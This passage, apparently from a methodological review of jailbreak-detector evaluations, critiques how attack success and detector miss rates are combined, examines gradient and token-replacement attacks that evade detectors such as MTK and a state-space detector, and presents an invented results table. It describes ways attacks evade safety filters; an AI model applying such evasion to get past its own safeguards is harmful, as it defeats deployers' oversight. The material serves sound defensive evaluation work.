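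Suppose an attack gets harmful answers with 50 of 100 prompts, and the detector misses 10 of the same 100. Multiplying the two rates gives 5%, but the share of prompts that both work and evade the detector is 10% if all 10 missed prompts are among the 50 that work, and zero if none are. The two percentages alone aren't enough to tell which case is true. If the testers had measured the 10% miss rate only on the 50 successful jailbreaks, the detector would have missed 5 of them, and 5% would be right.

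In general, for a success rate a and a miss rate m on the same prompts, the joint rate lies between

max(0, a + m − 1) and min(a, m).

The product may be too low, because a prompt that looks harmless to the model may be more likely both to get an answer and to escape detection. It may also be too high, because a search that puts too much weight on making prompts look harmless may produce ones that escape detection but no longer get a harmful answer.

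The researchers call their test prompts "jailbreak instances", so it is unclear whether all of them worked. They tried three evasion terms on Llama-2-7B, each with nine weights. For two of the terms, 17 of the 18 detection rates match a sample of 21 prompts, such as 76% (16 of 21) and 95% (20 of 21). At one setting, the ASR was 38% and the detection rate 52%, which fit 8 and 11 of 21. Eight successful jailbreaks could not give a detection rate of 52%, because four of eight is 50% and five is 63%. The researchers therefore seem to have measured misses on all the prompts, including any that failed to jailbreak the model.

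At that setting, 10 of the 21 prompts would have escaped detection, and those 10 could include none, some or all of the 8 successful prompts. The share of prompts that both succeeded and escaped detection could therefore be anywhere from 0% to 38%, while the paper gives 18%. If the headline test on Llama-2-7B also used 21 prompts, the 95% confidence interval for its 24% miss rate is 11% to 45%.

Re-optimising the attack to evade the detector changes both the attack success rate (ASR) and the detector's miss rate. As the weight on one evasion term rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the ASR fell from 62% to 21% and the miss rate rose from 20% to 71%. A deployer therefore can't reliably predict how well a new attack would do by multiplying the ASR from a test without a detector by a miss rate measured on old prompts.

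The sweep also includes a stronger setting than the headline one. The researchers chose the headline setting for its high ASR, but another evasion term gave a product of 19%, compared with the headline's 17%. That result came from the smallest weight they tried, so an even smaller one might have done better. The average detection rate of 85% includes seven settings in which the attack succeeded on at most 5% of requests, so it is weak evidence of how often useful attacks are detected.

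The search could probably be improved too. MTK's ranks have no usable gradient, so the researchers optimised distances between internal states instead. GCG could still have used the detector's real score to choose among its candidates, which would have been a better test for gradient masking.

The comparison with other detectors mostly holds despite these problems. On Llama-2-7B, HiddenDetect flagged only 4% of attack prompts and the ASR was 81%, so its joint rate is between 77% and 81%. MTK's joint rate is at most 24% at the headline setting. The strongest conclusion these results support is that MTK resisted these attacks much better than the four other detectors did, at a threshold meant to flag 5% of harmless prompts. With the threshold set to flag 0.1% of harmless prompts, MTK detected only 19% of ordinary GCG prompts, which were not designed to evade it.

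### The state-space detector and the size of the permitted change

The state-space detector flags any prompt that scores above zero. In the embedding attack described earlier, 100 steps of gradient search lowered the average score only from 3.681 to 3.675, probably more because the attack was limited to small changes than because the detector is robust.

A 20-token prompt has 15,360 numbers, 768 for each token, and spreading the permitted distance of 0.5 equally over them would change each by only 0.004. More steps would not help much once the search had reached that limit. If the score kept falling at the same rate, the attacker would need about 600 times the permitted distance to bring it to zero. Repeating the attack with larger limits would have shown whether the score stayed high when the changes were big enough to matter.

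In the paper's token-level tests, the researchers attacked 30 plain harmful requests, replacing at most one token in each of ten steps. An attacker who saw only the detector's score got 93.3% of the requests past it by trying tokens similar to the one at the most influential position. An attacker who used gradients to rank replacements got all of them past. The embedding result was therefore not evidence that the detector could withstand changes to the text.

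Neither attack worked on requests wrapped in role-play templates. According to the paper, this is because the template spreads the signs of harm over many positions. But the detector averages over all the tokens, so ten replacements may have little effect on a long prompt. Running the attacks for more steps would show how much the limit of ten replacements contributed to this result.

The paper calls these evasion rates "ASR", but they don't measure how often the model gave harmful answers. The gradient attack could use replacements from the whole vocabulary, so it may sometimes have removed the harmful request.

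The false alarm rate also needs to be measured at the same threshold as the attack. At a threshold of zero, the detector flagged 55.7% of harmless prompts on sensitive subjects. Raising the threshold to 2.46 reduced this to 1.0%, and the detector still caught 99.0% of the fixed attacks. But the token attacks used the threshold of zero. At 2.46, an attacker would have to lower a typical score by only about 1.2 instead of 3.7, so evasion would be easier.

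The title's "bounded reachability" refers to a mathematical guarantee, but the proof covers only a small classifier of toxic comments, not the jailbreak detector. The proof certified 59% of the comments against changes smaller than a typical typo. The strongest conclusion the results support is that the detector recognises familiar jailbreak templates but offers almost no protection against someone who can replace a few words in a plain request.

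### A model results statement

The earlier specification sets the rules before a test. The statement below reports a result for the same invented system, a chat model with input and output filters, in a form a deployer could use. All figures are invented.

| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Access | White-box for the model and both filters, including thresholds |
| Inputs | One user message of up to 400 tokens, in any wording; no control tokens or prefilling |
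| Attacks | Gradient search fitted to both filters; text-only rewriting search against the complete system |
| Search budget | Per request, 256,000 trials for the gradient search and 2,000 for the rewriting search, all on a private copy |
| Submission and draws | One submitted query per request; one answer at temperature 0 |
| Judge | Two people read all 300 final answers; a third settled disagreements |
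| Harmful answers without an attack | 3 of 300 (1%) |
| ASR | 27 of 300, or 9.0% (95% interval 6.3% to 12.8%) |
| Successes by method | Gradient search 21, rewriting search 12, including 6 requests broken by both |
| Benign refusal rate, ordinary requests | 8 of 1,000, or 0.8% (0.4% to 1.6%) |
| Benign refusal rate, chemistry and security students | 18 of 300, or 6.0% (3.8% to 9.3%) |

This lets the deployer say, "An attacker with our weights and filters, using the searches we tested, could get harmful answers to about 9% of requests like these with a single message. A better search might succeed more often."

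The deployer can't claim that the system blocks 91% of jailbreaks, because the test covered only two searches and one collection of requests. If the testers had used only fixed prompts, as Reš and colleagues did, the deployer would have to limit the claim to an attacker who doesn't know about the filters.
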